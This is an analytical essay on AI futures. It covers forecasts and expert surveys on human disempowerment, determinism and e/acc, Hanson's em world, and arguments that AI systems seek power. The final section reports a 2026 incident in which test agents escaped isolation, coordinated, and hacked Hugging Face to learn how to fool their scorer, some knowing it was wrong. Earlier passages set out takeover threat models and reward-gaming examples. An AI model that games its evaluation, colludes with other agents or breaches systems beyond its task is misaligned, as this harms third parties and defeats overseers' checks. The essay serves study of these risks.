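The following forecast is invented, so its numbers are not estimates. It divides the future into three cases. In a takeover, AI systems seize control. In a drift, people delegate more and more until AI holds most of the power. In the third case, people keep authority over the decisions that matter most. For each case, the last two columns give the chance that most people fare well and the chance that most people hold power.

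| Case | Probability of the case | People fare well | People hold power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Drift of power to AI | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Retained human authority | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The chance of holding power is below 1 even where humans retain authority, because a few of them might keep it for themselves. To get the overall chance that people fare well, the forecaster multiplies each case's probability by the chance of faring well in it, and adds the results:

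$$0.2\times0.1+0.5\times0.6+0.3\times0.9=0.59$$

The same calculation for power gives

$$0.2\times0+0.5\times0.1+0.3\times0.9=0.32$$

So this forecaster can consistently say both that people will probably live well and that they will probably lose power. A newspaper could call the forecast optimistic or pessimistic and still report every number correctly.

The table gives only a range for how often welfare and power go together. Where humans retain authority, between 80 and 90 per cent of futures have both, and in a drift at most 10 per cent do. Overall, the probability that people have both is between 24 and 32 per cent. The probability that they live well without power, much as a well-kept pet or a passive shareholder does, is between 27 and 35 per cent, which is a large share of the forecast.

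Suppose that new laws moved 20 points of probability from drift to retained authority. The chance that people fare well would rise by only 6 points, to 65 per cent, but the chance that they hold power would rise by 16, to 48 per cent. The value of those laws therefore depends on whether mattering means faring well or holding power. The welfare total is also sensitive to the estimate for drift. If people had a 30 per cent chance of faring well in a drift, rather than 60, the total without the new laws would drop from 59 to 44 per cent, while the figure for power would stay the same.

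### What surveys of experts found

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. Answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

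By the next round, the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

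A low response rate matters if people who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in 2023 by comparing how readily different groups of researchers responded. Such a check can catch an imbalance between countries or career stages, for example, but not between worried and unworried people who are otherwise alike. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate the method, partly because her group described it too briefly in 2022. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it samples from. The answers also predate every AI system released in 2025 and 2026.

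The wording also creates a difficulty by combining survival and power in one number. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 1 per cent chance and permanent disempowerment 9 per cent gives the same answer as one who thinks the reverse. It is also unclear whether a comfortable population without influence has suffered something "similarly" severe. Someone who held the invented forecast above could answer 20 per cent by counting only takeover, or as much as 68 per cent by counting every future in which most people permanently lack power. Another question in the series comes closer to welfare. Respondents divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to extremely bad (for example, human extinction), and decide for themselves what else counts as good.

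The wording of the question also changes the dates researchers give. In the latest round, they gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap.

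Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely human extinction or disempowerment is and arrived at 10 per cent, the same as the latest median estimate from humans. This result doesn't independently support the human estimate because, as Kauk warns, the models probably learned the figure from published polls.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead puts specific, numerical questions to experts, practised forecasters and the public, and scores their accuracy over time, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article. In late spring 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10 per cent of the world's population. Such a catastrophe would not necessarily end the species, and the question does not cover a future in which everyone lives on under machine rule. In an earlier tournament, the institute asked about extinction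 alone. Estimates of the chance that AI causes it by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th.

A forecast from LEAP, the institute's standing panel of experts, is easy to misread. The average panellist predicted that, by 2030, 23 per cent of the panel would say that AI had come closest to a "rapid" scenario of progress. The institute first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress and corrected it after criticism, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The two can differ widely. If every panellist were certain that exactly 23 per cent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the average prediction would be 23 per cent, even though all of them would be sure that most of the panel would choose something else. The forecast is also about the speed of AI progress, and not directly about any of the six senses of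 mattering.

A newer but much smaller survey shows the gap between plausible and probable. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, gives the results. About 64 per cent found it somewhat or very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good, while 19.4 per cent expected it to be somewhat negative and 9.7 per cent extremely negative. Researchers can consistently give both answers, since a serious risk may still be unlikely to end in disaster. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether a "good" long-run effect meant comfort, freedom or something else.

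Emerj, a company that publishes research on AI in business, interviewed 32 researchers with doctorates for *After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?* It asked them about the role of humans in a world where machine intelligence far exceeds ours. It reports that 63 per cent thought humans would still have a role, 33 per cent were very unsure, and one person was certain that humans would become irrelevant. These percentages fit 27 answers but not 32, so some interviewees apparently gave no usable answer. Emerj doesn't explain how it chose the interviewees, and the interviews are older than today's AI systems.

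The larger problem is that adding the answers together produces a majority whose members understand the word "role" in different ways. Some of Emerj's optimists expected people to set the goals that machines pursue, which would give people power. The economist Robin Hanson expected biological humans to be rich capitalists who direct spending from a distance, much like the passive shareholder. András Kornai predicted that the rich would live comfortably and that "the poor will be ignored", so only some people would matter in the future he expected.

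### Why the numbers are hard to check

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Both remarks can be right, because a person may have to act on a probability without a good way to estimate it.

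We trust a weather forecaster's 10 per cent chance of rain because it has rained on about one in ten of the many days that got that forecast. We have no such record for humanity's future, and if people go extinct, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If people survive the century, that will be evidence for a forecaster who gave extinction a 10 per cent chance over one who gave it 50, but only by a ratio of 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. It would barely help us choose between forecasts of 10 per cent and 1 per cent.

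Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021, correctly anticipated training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on chip exports. This is some reason to take his views on AI development seriously, but it doesn't test his judgement about how AI would use power or what people would do if they had none.

Forecasters who lack a track record often look for a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and count how those turned out. For advanced AI, they disagree about which cases are similar. The record is reassuring if AI is one more technology, since no technology has yet wiped out humanity, but it is worse if AI is more like a new and more capable species. The Neanderthals died out after living alongside *Homo sapiens*, although one of Emerj's interviewees, Pieter Mosterman, used that period of coexistence as an encouraging comparison for a future with many kinds of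 intelligence.

Hopes and fears may also affect the numbers. Researchers who have built careers on AI have a reason to hope it turns out well, and people who have spent years warning about it have a reason to think the danger is large. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments such people made in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes, and much less in their values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will become capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

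Evidence should help resolve disagreements of that kind, yet when an earlier project brought opposing experts together for months, their views converged little. The podcast study can't explain why, because Koçak and colleagues examined the reasons speakers gave in public, which may differ from what convinced them. A speaker's hopes could have shaped a forecast even if the speaker defended it entirely with claims about causes.

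## Why a forecast is not a recommendation

If LeCun and Yampolskiy settled their disagreements about causes and arrived at the same forecast, they still could not decide what to do from the forecast alone. David Hume made the general point in the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He noticed that writers on morality would describe how things are and then, without explanation, start stating how they ought to be. He argued that an "ought" adds something new, so the writer owes the reader a reason for it. Most philosophers now hold that purely factual premises do not logically entail a conclusion about what anyone should do.

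The argument "Machines will soon do all paid work, so we should build them faster" needs another premise to work, for instance that people would be better off without jobs. The experience of retired and unemployed people is evidence for or against that premise. But anyone who uses a forecast to support a recommendation has to state their value judgement, so that others can dispute it.

An AI future can seem likely or unlikely, and good or bad, and people hold all four combinations of these views. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, consider the automation of all jobs both certain and desirable. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that works towards it. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by someone who also believes that technology largely sets its own course, accepts much of the forecast but does not welcome it, arguing that governments that no longer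 need their citizens' labour may not give them good lives. The AI Futures Project favours its own Plan A but considers it unlikely. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), was not even slightly worried that robots would wipe out mankind, but thought that their doing so would be the worst thing that had ever happened.

### The Age of Em

Caplan was arguing with his colleague Robin Hanson, who had tried harder than most futurists to separate what he forecast from what he approved of. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumed that engineers could scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer, and worked out the consequences. The copy, which he calls an em (short for emulation), has the original's memories, skills and habits. Hanson thought ems might be cheap within about a century, and that ordinary AI software would then be less than halfway to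 human ability. AI's progress since 2016 makes it look much less likely that ems will arrive before human-level AI.

Most of the forecast follows from how easily ems can be copied. If a job pays more than it costs to rent the hardware, somebody gains by making another copy to do it, and the extra workers push the wage down. Hanson expected almost all wages, even those of brilliant ems, to fall to at most about four times the cost of the hardware. Factories could turn out workers as fast as machines, so the economy might double every few weeks. Copies of the thousand or so most productive people would earn most of the wages and work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experienced. Most ems would be made for one short task and then deleted.

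Biological humans could not earn a wage in this world. They would live on what they owned, and their total wealth would grow quickly even as their share of the world's wealth shrank. Ems would feel gratitude towards humans but not respect. Hanson compared these humans with today's retirees, whom workers rarely kill or rob, though he found the humans' fate harder to predict than the ems'. The comparison is less comforting because human property rights would have to survive a thousand years or more of politics as the ems experienced it. Hanson suggested that the era might last a year or two, and a typical em would think a thousand times faster than a person.

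Hanson put the odds that his forecast was completely accurate at less than one in a thousand, as Fitch noted when interviewing him in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he said that the scenario might not happen at all, but that the future was important enough to deserve a book on each of a hundred scenarios. He told Caplan that he was an expert "on facts, not on values". In *My Questions For Bryan*, he asked critics to judge the breadth and accuracy of his predictions against what other academics would have managed with the same assumptions, and not to judge him much on how likely or attractive they found the scenario. That is fair, because a reader who would hate the em world still needs to know whether wages in it would collapse.

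Caplan put Hanson at the 20th percentile. Caplan expected employers to copy the most "robot-like" people and treat them as slaves, which would make at least 90 per cent of the book's details wrong. Hanson answered that he couldn't see how the ems' personality would affect wages, traffic or the size of cities. He is right about wages, which would fall because copying is cheap, regardless of who is copied. His answer is weaker for law, politics and culture, which would depend greatly on whether the workers were slaves.

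Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, accepted nearly all of the main forecast but disliked the future it described. Hanson recounts in *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply to Alexander's review, that Alexander expected employers to strip ems of sexual desire, leisure and stray thoughts until they were "effectively inhuman". Alexander doubted that calling such workers conscious would mean anything. Hanson replied that people who take breaks get more done, that people whose minds wander find problems nobody had assigned them, and that love helps people form alliances. He also pointed out that Alexander worked very hard and was the sort of person an em economy would copy.

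This dispute is partly about facts and partly about whether a life like an em's is worth creating. Hanson assumed that brains are so complicated that engineers could make only a limited set of changes to them. One reader of his reply objected that an em doing the same work with 10 per cent less computing power could take over a whole industry, so the research needed to produce one would be very profitable. If that research succeeded, the useful habits Hanson listed might not last, and he did not assure readers that they would in the long term.

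### Where Hanson goes beyond prediction

*The Age of Em* also goes beyond prediction. Near the end, Hanson judges that the em world does well by utilitarian standards because it contains so many creatures who find their lives worth living. He recommends speeding up research on modelling brain cells, which would bring ems sooner. That recommendation depends on his judgement that their world would be good.

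Caplan asked Hanson to rate futures from 0 to 10. Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally, and 5 to one that reaches the em stage, because civilisation would then have a decent chance of continuing. If biological humans went extinct a year after that, the score would fall only to 4.9. Never reaching the em stage therefore lowers the score by 3 points, thirty times as much as the extinction does. Caplan accused him of treating human extinction as a minor drawback of progress. Hanson answered that a tenth of a point is a huge harm if the whole future is hugely valuable. Both descriptions fit the scores, because a loss can be enormous by any ordinary measure and still be small compared with what Hanson hopes to gain.

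Hanson went further in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), which urges people to let their artificial descendants choose what they will become. Like Moravec, he counted AI systems as our descendants because they inherit human culture. He added that natural selection favours creatures who favour their descendants, however strange, and concluded that people who fight AI because it is strange are making "a huge evolutionary mistake". But an evolutionary mistake is only behaviour that leaves fewer descendants, and by that standard using contraception is also a mistake. Hanson's advice depends on the premise that people should care about whatever inherits their culture. Many people may accept that premise, and the moral case for AI successors depends on it, but it does not follow from natural selection.

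Hanson also doesn't accept every change in values that he foresees. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he now predicts that present-day culture, which changes fast with little competition to weed out its failures, will lead to a falling population and an end to innovation within 50 to 100 years. He discusses possible remedies with Ivan in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. He seems to fear changes that competition hasn't tested and to trust the rest. That preference is a value judgement, and it shows that he doesn't approve of a future just because he expects it.

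### From "will" to "should", and back

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) goes from prediction to approval more openly. Its supporters want technology, and AI in particular, to advance as fast as possible. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced the movement in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from the physical claim that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more free energy, the energy available to do work, and turn it into entropy, or disorder. It argues that life does this well, intelligent life does it better, and capitalism is a further form of intelligence that does it on a larger scale. The *Notes* conclude that people should follow "the will of the universe" and speed the process up, with no particular allegiance to biological life.

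Even if the physics is right, it describes a tendency, not a will, and nobody has a duty to assist a tendency. A forest fire also turns free energy into entropy, but nobody thinks that is a reason to start one. A reader made the same point with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her body to feed younger living things.

The *Notes* also contain a better argument. If intelligence and consciousness are valuable wherever they occur, and markets spread them fastest, we have a reason to let markets work. Its value premise is explicit, so a critic can ask whether intelligence is good regardless of what it does or whom it harms.

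The reverse error is to conclude that something won't happen because it would be terrible. Terrible things do happen. By most estimates, the plague that reached Europe in the 1340s killed at least a third of the population. A disaster is less likely if people see it coming and can act, but anyone who relies on this has to explain who will act and how. People who assume that governments will always look after citizens they no longer need, because the alternative is unthinkable, have not given that explanation.

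A third mistake is to stop asking whether an outcome is good once it seems inevitable. Santiago Cortés reports in *E/acc rising* that the e/acc manifesto holds that the engine of "technocapitalism" cannot be stopped. *The inevitability fetish* points out that people who argue this way treat three different claims as one: that nobody can stop AI, that nobody should, and that everyone should speed it up. Death, for example, is inevitable, but doctors are right to postpone it, and its inevitability is no reason to bring it on sooner. Accelerationists also weaken their own claim when they warn that regulation will slow progress, because people have at least some control over a process they can slow.

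### The case that AI's course is settled

Barnett and colleagues defend technological determinism more carefully. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley floor. They first argue that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Societies that had never met also arrived at similar solutions. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs, both societies had irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional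 armies.

Their second argument is that incentives favor replacing human workers entirely. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean one room, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They think almost every job can be automated this way, so a country that kept human workers in the process would fall behind. Attempts to hold back technologies that give a large and quick advantage have failed before. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within about five years.

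*Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago's reply to the essay, denies that history is so uniform. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Greeks built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. These cases refute the claim that every useful invention spreads as soon as people understand it. They are weaker evidence against the claim that competition eventually spreads the most useful inventions, because the Spanish later brought carts to Mexico.

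Drago's better objection is that the essay's claim is hard to test. Determinists can explain a restrained technology by saying its advantage wasn't decisive, and a late one by saying its time had not come. They could meet this objection by saying in advance how large an advantage counts as decisive and how long a delay would refute the theory. The evidence is also biased, because historians can list inventions that two people made at the same time but can't list all the ones that nobody made.

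Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the argument leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. He grants that humanity is not very coordinated now, but he sees a trend towards deliberate choice and thinks a civilisation able to choose could decide which technologies to develop. Such a civilisation would undercut the determinist case, but a slow trend towards it would not help much against a technology that arrives within a decade or two.

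Unlike many people who argue from inevitability, Barnett and colleagues also argue that full automation is desirable. They expect it to bring medical cures, longer lives, an end to chronic pain and great material wealth. Hume's objection to deriving an "ought" from an "is" does not apply to this argument. But if automation is inevitable, so are its benefits, and a company that hastens it can take credit only for bringing them sooner. Earlier cures would save lives, while later automation would give governments more time to decide who will own the machines and what everyone else will live on. They do not compare these benefits, though they admit that delay may be possible.

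### Technologies that people held back

The most direct evidence against inevitability is that people have refrained from developing some technologies or using them widely. In his Quillette essay, Hanson complains that fear has held back nuclear energy and genetic engineering, and he thinks the world would otherwise be richer and have flying cars. If he is right, the restraint was a mistake, but it did succeed in limiting these technologies.

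| Technology | What happened | Why it may not carry over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | New building nearly stopped in the United States | Coal, gas and oil could do the same job |
| Human cloning | No country has developed it | Any advantage would take decades to appear |
| Biological weapons | The United States gave them up, and a treaty banned them | The Soviet Union signed and secretly carried on |
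| Nuclear weapons | Nine states have them, and many that could build them have not | The materials are scarce and easier to monitor than software |

Barnett and colleagues discuss nuclear power and human cloning, and their replies are reasonable. Cheap substitutes make restraint easy, and one generation without cloned people proves little when the benefits would take several generations to appear. They cite nuclear weapons as a failure of control because many countries built them anyway. But most countries have not built them, despite the enormous military advantage, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. Treaties, inspections and promises of protection from allies could not keep the number of nuclear-armed countries at zero, but they kept it down, which is more control than a stream has over its course.

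Governments can also steer a technology by subsidizing a rival to it. Drago's example is renewable energy, which governments subsidized until it could compete with fossil fuels on price. He hopes that AI designed to assist workers could compete in the same way with AI designed to replace them. He acknowledges a weakness in the comparison, which is that people buy tools to help them work only while they still have jobs and money. Solar power had decades to become cheap, and a rival to full automation might have much less time.

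These cases show that people have delayed technologies, limited who has them and changed what gets built, though none shows that people could prevent advanced AI for ever. For someone who cares about human power, who has a technology may matter as much as whether it exists.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about people can affect what they do. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", and his example was a solvent bank that fails because a rumour that it is failing leads depositors to withdraw their money.

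Forecasts about AI can work the same way. Investors put money into what they expect to succeed, and skilled people want to work on it. Drago argues that talent is the real bottleneck, and reports that one researcher turned down a billion dollars from Meta. He says that Mechanize needs engineers, and that telling them automation is inevitable helps to recruit them. Mechanize's essay does end with an invitation to apply for a job. That gives the company a motive to exaggerate, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. And contrary to what Drago suggests, it is consistent to work for something one thinks inevitable, since a person may want it sooner or want a share of the profits.

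A small invented example shows how a forecast can bring about what it predicts. Two companies are each deciding whether to build a dangerous AI system. If neither builds, each gains 10. If both build, each gains 4. If only one builds, it gains 7 and the other gets nothing. Let *p* be the probability that a company assigns to its rival building. It does better by building when

$$4p+7(1-p)>10(1-p)$$

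which holds when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If a trusted forecaster announces a 50 per cent chance that each will build, both will. If the forecaster announces 40 per cent, neither will. Once the companies have built, the pessimistic forecaster looks vindicated, although both would have preferred the other result and could have had it.

The conclusion of this example depends on its numbers. If building alone were worth 12, each company would do better by building, whatever its rival did, and changing their forecasts would not help. They would need an enforceable agreement. Much of the dispute about inevitability is about which of these situations AI developers are in. Determinists assume that the reward for building alone is too large to refuse. People who expect a lone builder to lose control of its system should value that reward much less.

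People who resign themselves to a forecast can help make it come true. Voters who think nothing can stop AI from taking over their work have little reason to demand laws about it, and without that demand, politicians have little reason to pass any. The lack of opposition then looks like evidence that the forecasters were right.

Warnings can also prove false because people act on them. In the late 1990s programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the danger had never been serious, and it is still hard to say how much of the money was necessary. Anyone who helps to prevent an AI disaster will have the same difficulty showing that the work was needed. The same warning can also push people in opposite directions. On hearing that superintelligence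 is near, one government may seek a treaty and another may build faster. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee builds faster because it fears a Chinese rival. Forecasters can reduce the confusion by separating claims about the default path from predictions of how people will react.

### What "ought implies can" leaves in place

Determinists can still appeal to the principle, associated with Immanuel Kant, that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. If nobody can prevent full automation, nobody has a duty to prevent it, and nobody deserves blame when it arrives.

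The principle that no one has a duty to do the impossible doesn't make an unavoidable outcome any less bad. An earthquake that no one could have prevented is still a disaster. The principle also removes only the duties that are truly impossible to perform. A doctor who cannot save a patient can still relieve pain and tell the truth. Similarly, people who cannot stop AI from replacing human labour may still be able to delay that change, share the wealth it creates, or keep courts and elections working while it happens.

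No one has shown that halting AI is impossible, and people can try without knowing whether they will succeed. Rescuers search a collapsed building even when they are unlikely to find survivors, though they would stop if the search put too many other lives at risk. An attempt to halt AI could also do too much harm, for example by giving one government dangerous powers of surveillance. That risk is a reason to weigh the harms against the benefits, which determinists had hoped to make unnecessary.

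People can also be responsible for being unable to act. A driver too drunk to brake in time is still to blame, because the driver chose to drink. Similarly, a government that hands its essential services to AI systems and dismisses everyone who could run them may later be unable to take those services back, but it would still be responsible for that decision.

The word "can" is harder to apply to groups. No single engineer can prevent automation, but many engineers acting together might slow it, so each can truthfully say they are helpless even though the group has a choice. An engineer considering a job at Mechanize may reason that somebody else would take it. If so, accepting the job adds little harm, but it also adds little benefit, so the promise of earlier cures is little reason to apply.

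## AI systems that pursue goals of their own

People can choose how to use AI only while AI systems follow their instructions. A takeover by AI systems would end that choice. The best-known argument that this could happen is Joe Carlsmith's, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out as six claims about the years up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable price.
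2. They will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the ones before it. All but the last are predictions. The last is a value judgement, which some philosophers reject because they think our replacements might be wiser than we are.

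AI companies already compete to sell agents that need less supervision, so the incentives are hard to dispute. It is less clear that AI systems will be capable of overpowering humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, acknowledge the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production before they change anything. But AI might not have to be much cleverer than the best humans to overpower them. The LessWrong essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that AI systems can think faster than people, copy themselves cheaply and combine what many copies have learned.

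### Why a clever machine could have bad goals

The claims about alignment and power depend on two ideas in Nick Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine could be brilliant at science, business and persuasion and use all those abilities to make as many paper clips as possible. The thesis implies that a superintelligence wouldn't have to be good, but not that bad goals are likely.

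Some philosophers expect sufficiently intelligent minds to arrive at the same moral truths. Rendall and colleagues reply that this is contested, and that a machine might recognise those truths without acting on them, just as fraudsters often know that fraud is wrong but commit it anyway.

The way developers train AI gives reason to expect bad goals. Developers can't write down everything people value, so they reward something easier to measure. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn the wrong goal from the right rewards. Researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to seek the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. As Rendall and colleagues note, rewards shape what a system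 does but leave its reasons largely unknown, and the newest systems can often tell when someone is testing them.

Thorstad accepts that training will produce some misalignment. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it threatens nobody. To attempt a takeover, a system would have to care far too little about whether people lose power, or care so much about something else that it outweighs this concern. Thorstad argues that the known failures are far less severe than that, and that many of them involve very simple systems. Language models, by contrast, understand what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. Thorstad put the plan to GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, and it refused on the grounds that the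 goal was to save lives. The exchange shows that the model could recognise a harmful plan in conversation, but it is much weaker evidence of what an agent would do when such a plan helped it finish a job.

### Useful, pursued and pursued at any cost

Bostrom's other idea, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals have reason to want many of the same means, including money, energy, better technology and continued operation. For example, a machine can't cure cancer or make paper clips after someone switches it off, so either goal gives it a reason to keep running. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such means.

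Thorstad thinks this inference is too quick. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So an agent might not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. The takeover argument depends on a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power even to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, yet very few of the people who want a pay rise want power on that scale.

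One reply is that an AI could harm people without wanting to rule them. Rendall and colleagues worry most about harm as a by-product, for instance when a system uses up resources that people need. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. They also expect governments and leaders to demand AI that serves their interests, and they expect those who don't build up power to lose influence to those who do. An AI could then seek power because its owners wanted it to.

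The bank example also partly works against Thorstad. He stays honest because he has other values that outweigh the money, and the dispute is about whether an AI would have such values. Instrumental convergence can't settle that, because it only explains why a badly misaligned system would be dangerous whatever its goal. The argument still needs a reason to expect such a system.

### A theorem about keeping options open

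Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), and several later theorems build on their model. An agent moves between states of the world, and a reward function *R* gives each state a number. They define the agent's power in state *s* as

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\right]$$

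*V\** is the total reward, discounted by γ, that the best plan would collect from *s* onwards. 𝔼 averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per future step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in an "off" state that leads nowhere else has a power of 0.5, the average of such a number. An agent in a hallway that leads to nine rooms, and that can stay in any of them, has a power of 0.9, because the best of nine such numbers averages 0.9.

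Turner and colleagues proved a more general result by shuffling the rewards among the states. If one state offers all the options of another and more, it gives the agent more power in at least as many shufflings as it gives less. In the example, a patient agent choosing between the hallway and the off state would choose "off" only in the one shuffling out of ten where that state had the highest reward of the ten possible destinations. The researchers concluded that such agents would generally stop people from switching them off, and conjectured that the agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

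Thorstad objects that resisting shutdown is far less extreme than disempowering humanity. An agent that wanted to save the whales would also have reason to preserve its options. He cites Dmitri Gallow, who found that advanced agents may prefer to preserve options. But Gallow also argued that disempowering people might remove some options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

He also proposes replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states and the hallway still leads to nine rooms, the best destination is in Dreamland in 90 shufflings out of 99, or about 91 per cent. If this count predicts behaviour well, engineers could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. But a clever agent might see that counting sheep for ever is much like being off,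 in which case the number of states doesn't predict what it will do.

The most damaging objection is to the shuffling itself, because training does not assign values at random. Someone who helps an old woman across the road could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, and most shufflings of that person's values would favour one of those crimes. That doesn't mean the person came close to being a criminal, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random either. We therefore can't infer a probability of takeover from the theorem, but the objection doesn't show that the values training does produce are safe.

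### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and recorded reasoning.

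Many of the agents had received unintentionally impossible tasks. They already had a way to work out the answers, but they believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers they hadn't obtained as intended. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers. Instead they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but did not have time to check the results closely. The systems classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as showing a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure.

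This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Hundreds of agents sought access to other people's computers for the trivial aim of passing a test. The break-in also weakens Thorstad's argument from moral understanding. METR found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90 per cent of those already active on the message board quickly joined in. The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes one agent that refused because it judged the action malicious.

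The evidence on self-preservation is more surprising, because some agents risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others. One reasoned that the sacrifice was rational because its own prospects were already near zero. This fits Bostrom's account, in which staying in operation is only a means to an end. But here the end included other agents' success, a goal that nobody had given them.

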